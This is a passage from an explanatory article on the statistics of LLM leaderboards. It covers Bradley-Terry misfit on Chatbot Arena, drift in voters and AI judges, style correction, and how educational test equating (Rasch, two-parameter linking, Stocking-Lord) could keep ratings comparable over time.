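Tang and colleagues also tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. They used half of the battles to construct extra predictors and checked whether these improved the fit on the other half, which they shouldn't if Bradley-Terry is right. For Arena, predictors designed to detect cycles improved the fit (p = 0.001), while those based on the models' scores made no clear difference. A further test, which allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, rejected Bradley-Terry far more strongly, though drift over time could contribute to that.

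With so many battles, a test can detect departures too small to matter. Tang and colleagues compared ordinary Elo with a multidimensional version that can represent cycles, and scored both on how well they predicted the next vote. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.693. On Arena, Elo's loss was 0.6607 and the multidimensional version's was 0.6611, so the added flexibility did not improve its predictions.

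A more direct check is to compare the gap from two models' own battles with the gap implied by their results against shared opponents. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For unrelated models, the direct gap was on average 0.99 times the implied one, compared with half in the A-B-C example, so Arena's average discrepancy is much smaller. Individual pairs can still depart from the average in either direction. The votes showed 1.71 times the variation that chance alone would produce. The figure was 1.13 in a smaller set from 2025, where fewer votes per pair make the same misfit harder to detect.

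Transitivity is a weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model. It requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested it with AI judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. On individual instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity in 4% of cases when the three models differed clearly and in 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences broke it in 21% to 23% of cases regardless of how close the models were, largely because it favoured answers for their position in the prompt.

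Averaging over instructions removed the outright cycles, and Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo in both answer orders. But the gaps between models were still not additive. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. With additive gaps, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, a lead of 131 points. It won 72%, a lead of 164 points.

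AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed baseline, the most lopsided schedule possible. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. With both methods corrected for answer length, a full round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, against 95.0% for the standard method. But a round robin requires comparing every new model with every existing one. Xu and colleagues propose an adaptive schedule that needs only about log₂ M opponents in a pool of M models. It gave nearly the same ranking in their tests, but if the Bradley-Terry model fits the data poorly, the gaps between models can depend on this schedule too.

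### Different skills and near-copies

One source of misfit is that models are good at different things. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the models rank A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing, and C, A, B on translation. Within each kind, the higher-ranked model always wins, but over all prompts A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. When only A and B are compared, A leads by 120 points. When C joins and each pair is compared equally often, the fit gives all three the same score.

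*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to the choices language models make, which can look incoherent when they come from a mixture of consistent orderings. On Arena, though, full cycles seem to matter little. Bakshi and colleagues found that designing statistical models to represent cycles barely improved their predictions of votes left out of the fit, which agrees with the result for multidimensional Elo.

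The misfit is clearer for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes, excluding ties, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. The gap is 105 points from their direct battles and 73 points from their battles against other models. Fitting all the battles together gives a gap between these two values, which moves closer to 73 as battles against other models make up more of the data.

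Bakshi and colleagues explain this through the noise in each comparison. Two versions of one model share most of their habits, so a voter's likes and dislikes about those habits affect both answers and cancel out, and the vote depends on the few remaining differences. If the noise in the two perceived qualities has correlation ρ, the spread of their difference is proportional to √(1 − ρ). The Bradley-Terry scale measures quality in units of noise, so the same difference in quality gives a more lopsided result when ρ is higher.

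The log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as their scores imply, with unrelated pairs as the baseline. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. These multipliers depend on how the analysis treats ties, which are more common between related models. When ties count as half a win for each side, as on Arena, the multipliers drop to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The 2025 votes suggest the same pattern with less certainty. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters mostly to people who want to know how much a new version improved on the old one, which is a common use of such scores.

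### When two votes decide first place

Even with a fixed pool, very few votes can determine which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to confirm the change.

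In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the votes whose removal caused the swap, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model, either Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Upsets like these influence the ranking most because they are furthest from the predicted results.

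These are worst cases, and the scores hardly moved. For a model with 5,000 battles, removing a loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by only about 0.2 points. The top two must therefore have been practically tied, which a reader could also learn from a confidence interval. However, Huang and colleagues found cases where a model lost sole first place even in rankings based on such intervals.

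Changing other rankings required removing more votes: 28 of 29,845 for Arena's image leaderboard, and 92 of 3,355 for MT-bench's human votes. MT-bench is a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues attribute its robustness to those questions and judges. Its small pool of six models may also have contributed, because they found that sensitivity depends on how close the scores are. Neither human nor AI judging produced consistently more robust rankings.

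For comparisons over time, upsets matter more than the swap at the top. If some votes are close to random, strong models will lose to weak ones more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. These extra losses lower the score of a strong model that meets many weak opponents. As weak models retire and strong models meet each other more often, this effect disappears, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

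### What the alternatives give up

Multidimensional ratings don't assume that each model has a single strength. The version that Tang and colleagues tested gives each model two lists of numbers, u and v, and predicts the log-odds of i beating j as u_i·v_j − u_j·v_i, which can represent cycles. However, it gives no single number for ranking the models, and fitting it takes more data. Ameli and colleagues keep one score per model and add correlations between models, which can capture near-copies. For 129 models, a full set of variances and correlations would have 8,385 parameters, so they use a simplified structure. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because different ones can fit the votes equally well.

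Bakshi and colleagues use a much smaller correction, with four to six parameters for ties and for how closely two models are related. Plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halves that error. When they applied the correction unchanged to new releases, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small to establish.

Game-theoretic ratings are designed to handle duplicate models. Nash averaging (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2018) is based on a game in which two players each pick a model and want theirs to win. The game's best mixed strategy, its Nash equilibrium, gives each model a weight, and a model's rating is its average result against that weighted mix. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such a method clone-invariant, meaning that adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change any model's rating.

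Clone invariance doesn't keep ratings stable when the new model isn't a clone. In the A-B-C example, A beats both others, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B and C each win 25% of the time against A, so they get the same rating, although B beats C three times in four. If a new model beats everyone, it replaces A as the only opponent that affects the ratings. This may be reasonable for finding the best current model, but it makes ratings hard to compare over time because the reference changes with every new leader.

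Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, add a third player who chooses prompts and is rewarded for separating the models. They started with 500 prompts and 17 models, then added up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply, but it stayed first under their ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place means little, though the stability of its rank is informative. The method needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt, whereas an Arena visitor's prompt normally goes to only two models. The ratings also depend on a rule for choosing an equilibrium, because a three-player game can have many. Marris and colleagues avoid that choice with ratings that are always unique, but these still need the full table of results.

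A simpler option is to score each type of prompt separately, as Arena does with its creative-writing board. This helps when models have different strengths, and it would recover the three consistent orders in the coding, writing and translation example. It wouldn't help with the first A-B-C example, where the easy prompts would show no gaps and the hard ones infinite gaps. It also leaves fewer votes for each type, so the standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes grows to 20 if those votes are split evenly over ten types.

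Separately fitted leaderboards also have unrelated zero points, so a higher score in coding than in writing doesn't mean that a model is better at coding. *Polyrating* (2024) addresses both problems by giving each model a base rating plus an adjustment for each task, which lets the tasks share data. An overall score still requires deciding how much weight to give each type of prompt, as with multidimensional benchmark indices, and the gap between a model that is good at coding and one that is good at writing depends on those weights.

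## Changes in the judges and the prompts

The gap between two models' scores can also change when the pool stays the same, because voters may judge differently from one year to the next and bring different prompts. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, pairwise scores should not change if a voter simply becomes stricter with all models alike.

### Severity, noise and taste

British exam boards adopted paired comparison in the 1990s partly for this reason. To check whether a grade means the same at different boards, senior examiners read two exam scripts at a time and pick the better one. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, spells out why it doesn't matter that some examiners are harsher than others. If script A has quality S_A, judge J has severity F_J and e is a random error, the judge perceives

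D_A = S_A − F_J + e_A and D_B = S_B − F_J + e_B,

and picks A when D_A is larger. The difference is

D_A − D_B = S_A − S_B + e_A − e_B,

which no longer contains F_J. A judge who marks both scripts down by the same amount still picks the same one.

This requires the judge to pick one of the two. If judges may call a tie, they can differ in how large a difference they still count as a tie. The exam boards' studies therefore allowed no ties, and examiners who couldn't decide might be told to toss a coin.

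Noise doesn't cancel, as the earlier example of coin-flip votes showed. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sharpness γ_k, so that

P(i beats j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)).

A judge with half the usual sharpness turns a gap of 400 points into 200 and a gap of 100 into 50. If only half of the votes come from such judges, the gaps shrink to 281 and 75, which are no longer in a 4-to-1 ratio. The votes show only how sharp the judges are relative to each other. If all of them became less sharp by the same factor, the fitted gaps between the models would shrink and the judges would appear unchanged.

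A change in what voters value is harder to correct for. Suppose model A leads B by 150 points on accuracy and trails by 100 on presentation, while C leads D by 50 on accuracy and matches it on presentation. Voters who weight the two qualities equally put A ahead of B by 25 points, and C ahead of D by 25 as well. If accuracy later gets 70% of the weight, the gaps become 75 and 35. No conversion table could turn the old scores into the new ones, because two equal gaps have become unequal. This violates Bramley's condition that judges may differ in severity but must share the same idea of what makes one script better than another.

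### Rising standards on unchanged models

Arena's voters became stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of frozen models. These are models whose version does not change, such as dated vendor snapshots or models with fixed open weights. The sample excludes product names that can point to a changing model.

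They assume that a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches some threshold of quality, and otherwise prefers the better one. A rising threshold should then produce more "both are bad" votes on the same pair. To measure this, they estimated how verdicts changed over time within each pair, in percentage points a month:

| Verdict on the same pair | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
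|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all these votes, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For all fourteen, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

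The models on the platform improved over the same months. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so voters may have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved.

Harder prompts could explain only part of the trend. Controlling for language, topic, difficulty and conversation length lowered it only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy English prompts. Changes in the settings vendors use to serve a fixed model probably don't explain all of it either, because the rise appeared for open-weight models and for models whose answers kept a stable length. The rise also continued between changes to the site's interface.

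The evidence that individual voters changed comes from following the same network addresses over time. Among 24,508 addresses seen for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same address judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. A change in who votes would not by itself explain why the same addresses became harsher, although these tests follow individuals imperfectly because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

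Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next. This suggests that voters adjusted slowly to better AI in general, but the data can't establish the cause. The quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over those months, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. The votes also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely and found more flaws.

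The last row of the table matters most for pairwise scores. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. The 95% interval for the change over those months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. For a typical pair, where the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, the rating gap could therefore have changed by up to about 15 points in either direction.

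The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months, to as much as 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 percentage points below. A fall from 72% to 67%, for example, would shrink a gap from 164 rating points to 123. The drop isn't visible in the trend over the whole period, probably because voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024. Chen and colleagues point out that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models. Still, noisier judging would also move the share towards 50%, so the evidence for stable relative verdicts comes from 2024 alone. Even in 2024, the share is an average over many pairs, so a widening gap in one pair could offset a narrowing gap in another.

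Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards three did. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, and it can be estimated from frozen models judged in the same month. However, the correction only adjusts how often voters reject both answers. It wouldn't restore a gap between models that had changed because voters became noisier or developed different tastes.

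### How stricter voters can narrow the gaps

Judges' severity cancels out only in votes that pick a winner. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, as in Arena's early code and in Chen and colleagues' own ratings, judges can change the scores by becoming stricter, even if their preference between the two models stays the same.

As an illustration, suppose the stronger model always wins 70% of decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties. If b is the share of "both are bad", the stronger model's score is

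0.7(1 − b) + 0.5b = 0.7 − 0.2b.

With the starting share of 15.5% in the fourteen repeated pairs, this gives 66.9% and a gap of about 122 points. With the later share of 23.3%, it gives 65.3% and a gap of about 110 points. The models seem to have moved 12 points closer, although every voter who chose between them chose exactly as before. Adding a constant 19% of ordinary ties makes both gaps smaller, but the gap still shrinks by almost as much, from 93 points to 82.

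The same rise in rejections takes more points off a wider rating gap. If the stronger model wins 90% of decisive votes, the gap falls from about 285 points to 248. On the same pairs, Chen and colleagues estimate that rejections rose by a total of 17.8 percentage points between May 2023 and August 2024. A rise of that size from 15.5% would reduce the 122-point gap to 95.

This would compress the leaderboard unevenly. Across all battles, rejections ended near where they began because newer and better models replaced the old ones. The compression would affect pairs of old models that stay in service, which are the natural pairs to use when comparing one year with another.

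Leaving the "both are bad" votes out of the fit would keep the gap in the example at 147 points throughout. This only partly solves the problem, because stricter voters also change which battles end with a winner. If voters reject both answers mostly on hard prompts, where the stronger model has its largest advantage, the remaining votes will understate that advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. The ratings would be computed from the first question, and the second would track how strict voters are.

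### A changing mix of prompts

Voters also choose the prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, English fell from over 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Chinese, Russian and Korean gained share. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. Such changes are not limited to Arena. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds significant shifts in users' prompts over time, between groups of users and between regions.

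A change in the mix of prompt languages affects the score gap between two models only if one model's win rate against the other varies by language. Suppose A beats B in 75% of English battles and 55% of the others. If 80% of prompts are in English, A wins 71% of battles overall and leads by 156 points. If 50% are, A wins 65% and leads by 108 points, even though neither the models nor the judges' preferences have changed.

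The platform's decisions can suddenly change the mix of votes, as when Arena began to count votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026. Arena reports that the prompts in these chats are longer and harder, involve more coding and instruction following, and come after earlier conversation. It also planned to add the votes collected since March, and warned that scores would shift slightly. Harder prompts should widen some score gaps, because fewer of them allow two equally good replies, but models that do worse in long conversations will fall relative to the others.

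A platform can hold the prompt mix fixed by estimating A's win rate separately for English and other languages and always combining the results with weights of 80% and 20%. In the example, A then keeps its 71%. This method needs enough votes in every category and corrects only for recorded differences. English coding questions from 2026 may be harder than those from 2023 despite having the same labels. Fixed weights also become less relevant to current users, so a platform might publish one score for comparison over time and another for today's prompts.

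### Correcting for style

Voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction that adds four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j + β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + β_3x_3 + β_4x_4),

where each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each β measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The fit estimates the βs together with the strengths. A model's score then describes how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and layout.

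The corrected score is a different quantity from the original, so turning the correction on changes the scores of models that are themselves the same. The platform can repair this break because it still has the old votes and can refit them with the new terms, which puts every model on the new definition.

The correction helps less if voters' style preferences change over time. Suppose long answers raised a model's score by 60 points in one year and 20 in a later year. A single coefficient fitted to equal numbers of votes from both years would be about 40, which would leave the model's score 20 points too high in the first year's battles and 20 points too low in the second's. Fitting a separate coefficient for each year would avoid this, but the estimates would be more uncertain.

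A longer answer may also be more complete, and a statistical correction for length can't separate voters' preference for extra words from their preference for extra content. If newer models write longer answers because they solve more of the problem, the correction will remove some real progress.

### Replacing an AI judge

AI judges raise the same problems more severely, because a single decision can replace the entire panel. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. Gemini 2.5 wins 79.0% of the time with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moves it from second place to eighth and from 230 rating points above the baseline to 6 below. The reported margins of error, about 2 percentage points each, don't account for the choice of judge.

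*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such biases in the same way that style correction handles length, by adding terms to the fit for the order of the answers, their length and the judge's preference for models from its own company. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, that preference was estimated at 0.411 on the log-odds scale, or about 71 rating points. The estimate has no confidence interval, and the favoured models' scores reportedly rose after the correction, although removing favouritism would be expected to lower them. The correction changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models.

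A better judge would be worth a break in the series, but a newer judge isn't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on four sets of answers with known labels. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets, but moving from one MiniMax release to the next never did. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) likewise finds no consistent gain from using newer versions to judge search results. On one test, Gemini Flash peaked at version 3.6 and then declined in the next two versions.

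*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring how replacing a judge affects old scores. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, which reviewers had already assessed. The models scored the proposals directly rather than comparing them in pairs, but the results show which changes would cancel in a pairwise comparison.

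Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A shift like this mostly cancels out when the judge compares two texts. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones 0.43 higher, so the gap between weak and strong grew by 1.23. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

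Someone using these judges to select the best 30% of proposals would have seen 37% to 59% of the selection change between versions. Some of that change is noise, because the same version also gives some different judgments on a second pass. Beyond this noise, the version change added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang had little success converting old scores into new ones. Even a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. For Gemma, every conversion they tried was worse than leaving the scores unchanged. They had more success with a later pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and the two models placed a proposal on opposite sides of a cut-off in 33% of cases. Calibration on 48 fixed texts reduced that to 19%.

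Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a fixed set of texts before using it. If its scores bunch together, the developer should not use it. If it changes the order of the texts, the developer should score the old material again. Converting the old scores is enough only if the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang settled the exact limits after seeing some of the results. The outcome also depends on the material. The Mistral version that failed on proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

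Such a test assumes that the developer knows about the replacement. A judge behind an online service can change without notice, so a falling score could come from either the product under test or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes by having the current judge regularly rescore fixed answers that people have already labelled. The product can't affect those answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

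*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the cases it evaluates change. People's tastes may also change. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with AI judges trained on millions of its users' votes. If such a judge were never retrained, it would continue to reflect the tastes of the voters it learned from. Regular retraining would keep it in line with current voters, but each retrained version would be a new judge.

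If the old answers still exist, it is safest to have the new judge compare them again and then refit all the scores. Every model then has a score from the same judge, although scores that were already published change. Arena did this in October 2026, when it began using an AI judge to decide which commands had failed in its agent sessions and also changed the scoring formula. Many models moved on the leaderboard, and Arena promised to publish recalculated past scores. Human votes can't be redone this way, because the voters of 2023 can't judge the models of 2026, and today's voters would judge the old answers by today's standards.

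## How educational tests put different exams on one scale

Exam boards need scores that mean the same thing from year to year, but they can't have last year's students sit this year's exam. The SAT, an American college admissions test, began linking its editions through shared questions in 1941 (Moses 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*).

If the average on a 40-question exam rises from 27 to 30 when the questions change, the new students may be stronger or the new questions may be easier. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives this example and discusses converting the scores so that every session averages 50. Students could then raise their scores by taking the exam with weaker students, and the average would stay at 50 even if students improved over time. A leaderboard that sets its models' average to 1000 has the same problems.

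Shared questions offer a way out. In another of Kolen's examples, two groups take different versions of a 100-question exam, and 20 questions appear in both:

| Group | Exam version | Average on the exam | Average on the 20 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 72 | 13 (65%) |
| B | 2 | 77 | 15 (75%) |

Group B did 10 percentage points better on the shared questions. If it is that much better overall, it would have scored about 82 on version 1. It scored 77 on version 2, so version 2 seems to be about 5 points harder, even though its average score was higher.

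Kolen warns that this is a considerable oversimplification and that a proper method might even find version 2 easier. The difficulty is deciding how many exam points a 2-point lead on the shared questions is worth. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 on the whole exam and 3.5 on the shared questions. Matching the two scales by their standard deviations makes the lead worth 8.6 exam points, so version 2 is 3.6 points harder. Another approach uses regression to predict exam scores from scores on the shared questions. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the lead is worth 7.7 points and version 2 is 2.7 points harder. If the correlation is 0.5, the lead is worth 4.3 points and version 2 is 0.7 points easier.

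According to Moses, regression methods have less error overall when the groups are similar, while matching the scales step by step is less biased when the groups differ a lot. The older linear methods differ in the same way. *Linear equating models for the common-item nonequivalent-populations design* (Kolen and Brennan, 1987) shows that Levine's method, which uses estimates of error-free scores, gives more weight to group differences than Tucker's regression method does. All of these methods give the same results when the shared questions correlate perfectly with the exam, so the choice of method matters less as that correlation gets stronger.

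### Random groups, common people and common questions

In the simplest design, an exam board hands out the two versions alternately, so that neighbouring students get different ones. Apart from chance, the two groups should be equally able, so any difference between their average scores reflects the difficulty of the versions. The versions therefore don't need to share any questions. But the board has to use both on the same day, which is a problem if one is old and students may have seen it.

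The board can also have the same students take both versions. This measures the difference in difficulty much more precisely, because it compares each student's two scores. Suppose scores again have a standard deviation of 15. With 1,000 students in each of two random groups, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 points. If the same 1,000 students take both versions and their scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.21 points. Random groups would need ten times as many students per version to match that precision.

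Taking one exam can change how students perform on the next, though. If practice adds 2 points to whichever exam comes second, and everyone takes version 2 second, version 2 will look 2 points too easy. Boards therefore give half the students version 1 first and half version 2 first. This cancels the effect only if practice helps equally in both orders.

In a common-person design, only some students take both exams, and their results link the scores of students who took just one. The manual for the Rasch software Winsteps, *Equating and linking tests*, describes a chain of six ten-question tests in which some people take each neighbouring pair. The design assumes that these people are equally able on both occasions, which may be easier to arrange with a fixed version of an AI model than with students who keep learning.

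In the common-item design, each group takes only its own exam, and questions shared by both exams link the two. The groups may differ in ability, so Kolen and Brennan call them nonequivalent populations. Exam boards like this design because they need only one version per exam date. But it relies on a stronger assumption, that the shared questions keep the same difficulty relative to the other questions in both groups. This assumption can fail if questions leak or schools start teaching a topic differently.

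Once a board has linked two versions, it can add a third to the chain. In an example by Kolen, version 3 is one point easier than version 2, which is one point easier than version 1. A 30 on version 3 therefore equals a 29 on version 2 and a 28 on version 1, and students with these scores all receive a reported score of 14.

### Choosing the shared questions

The shared questions, which test developers call an anchor set, should be a small copy of the whole exam. In Kolen's example of what can happen otherwise, group A answers 70% of one type of question correctly and 80% of another, while group B does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of both types, each group averages 75%. But if three quarters of the anchor questions are of the type that B is better at, A gets 72.5% of them right and B gets 77.5%. The board would conclude that B is more able. If the two versions were equally hard,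 it would then wrongly decide that B's version was about 5 points harder and raise B's scores.

More anchor questions would reduce the random variation around this error but would not remove it. They also make it easier to cover every type of content, and the usual rule is at least 20 anchor questions or 20% of the exam. Moses also recommends that the anchor have about the same average difficulty as the exam, though it need not include questions as extremely easy or hard. The anchor questions should appear in similar positions in both versions, since a question at the end of a long exam may be harder than the same question at the start.

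Anchor questions can count towards a student's score or appear in a separate section that doesn't count. Students who recognise the unscored section may not try as hard, and their low anchor scores would then make the group look weaker than it is.

### The Rasch model and linking by a shift

The methods so far link total scores. Item response theory instead estimates an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question on one scale. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly as

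P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second player. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a student whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

As with Bradley-Terry scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and fitting software often sets it at the students' average ability. If a board fits two exams separately this way, each fit puts zero at the average of its own students, even when one group is much stronger. The shared questions reveal the difference, because they get lower difficulty estimates in the stronger group's fit.

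In an example by Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, 20 shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.76 in the first fit and 0.43 in the second. The questions are the same, so the second scale needs a shift of

0.76 − 0.43 = 0.33.

The board adds 0.33 to every ability and difficulty from the second fit, which would be a shift of 57 points on the Elo scale.

The shift aligns the origins of the two scales but doesn't change their units. The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak students equally sharply, and that this sharpness is the same in both fits. If many students in the second group guessed at random, the difficulties of the shared questions would be closer together in the second fit, and no single shift would align them all with the first. The Winsteps manual therefore tells users to plot the shared questions' difficulties from the two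 fits against each other. The points should lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1.

### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model lets questions differ in sharpness. Each question gets a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A student one unit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 62% of the time if the question's discrimination, a, is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2.

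Now neither the origin nor the unit is fixed. A board can stretch the scale by a factor A and shift it by B, as long as it adjusts the questions to match:

θ* = Aθ + B, b* = Ab + B, a* = a/A.

Every probability stays the same, because

a*(θ* − b*) = (a/A)(Aθ + B − Ab − B) = a(θ − b).

Linking the two fits means finding A, which converts the unit, and B, which moves the origin. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, object to treating this as score equating. They argue that the model already accounts for differences in difficulty between the exams, and that linking is necessary only because each fit needs a convention to get a unique answer, and the same convention puts different groups on different scales. If the model is wrong, converting between the scales with A and B does not correct the misfit.

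The mean/mean method gets A from the average discriminations of the shared questions:

A = mean(a) / mean(a*).

The mean/sigma method uses the spread of their difficulties instead:

A = SD(b*) / SD(b).

Both then choose the shift that makes the average difficulties agree:

B = mean(b*) − A · mean(b).

The starred values come from the fit whose scale the board wants to keep. If the exams share test-takers rather than questions, the same formulas work with the spread and average of those test-takers' abilities in the two fits.

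Cook and Eignor also give standard deviations for their 20 shared questions, 1.06 in the first fit and 0.97 in the second. From these, the mean/sigma method gives A = 1.09 and B = 0.29. For a student at 0.43, the average difficulty of the shared questions, the mean/sigma conversion and the Rasch shift both give 0.76. For a student at 3, the conversion gives 3.57 and the shift gives 3.33. An error in the unit therefore matters most for students far above or below the average difficulty of the shared questions.

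Averages and standard deviations are sensitive to a few badly estimated questions. The method named after Stocking and Lord, whose *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (1982) deals with the same problem of mismatched scales, compares predictions instead. For each of many ability levels, it adds up the probabilities of answering the shared questions correctly, which gives the expected score on the anchor set. It then chooses A and B to minimise

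Σ_θ [ Σ_i P(θ; a*_i, b*_i) − Σ_i P(θ; a_i/A, A·b_i + B) ]²,

where i runs over the shared questions. Two sets of estimates can look very different and still predict nearly the same answers.

A simulation by Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Two groups of 500 simulated students took 20-question tests with ten questions in common. The first group's ability had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second group's had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Separate fits gave both groups a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which hid the difference. Linking recovered some of it:

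| Method | Mean of second group | Standard deviation | Student two standard deviations above that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| Mean/mean | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.83 |

The mean/sigma method did badly because of a few easy questions. One had an estimated difficulty of −0.92 in the first fit and −3.34 in the second, but its estimated discrimination was also very low in the second fit. For an average student in the second group, the two sets of estimates therefore imply nearly the same chance of answering correctly, 74% and 77%. The Stocking-Lord method compares those chances, so the extreme difficulty estimate distorted its results less.

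All three methods used the same answers to the same questions. Mean/mean came closest to the true standard deviation here, but a single simulated data set of this size isn't enough to rank the methods. The results do show that a method can place the average student well and still be off by more than half a unit near the top.

### What happens to scores already published

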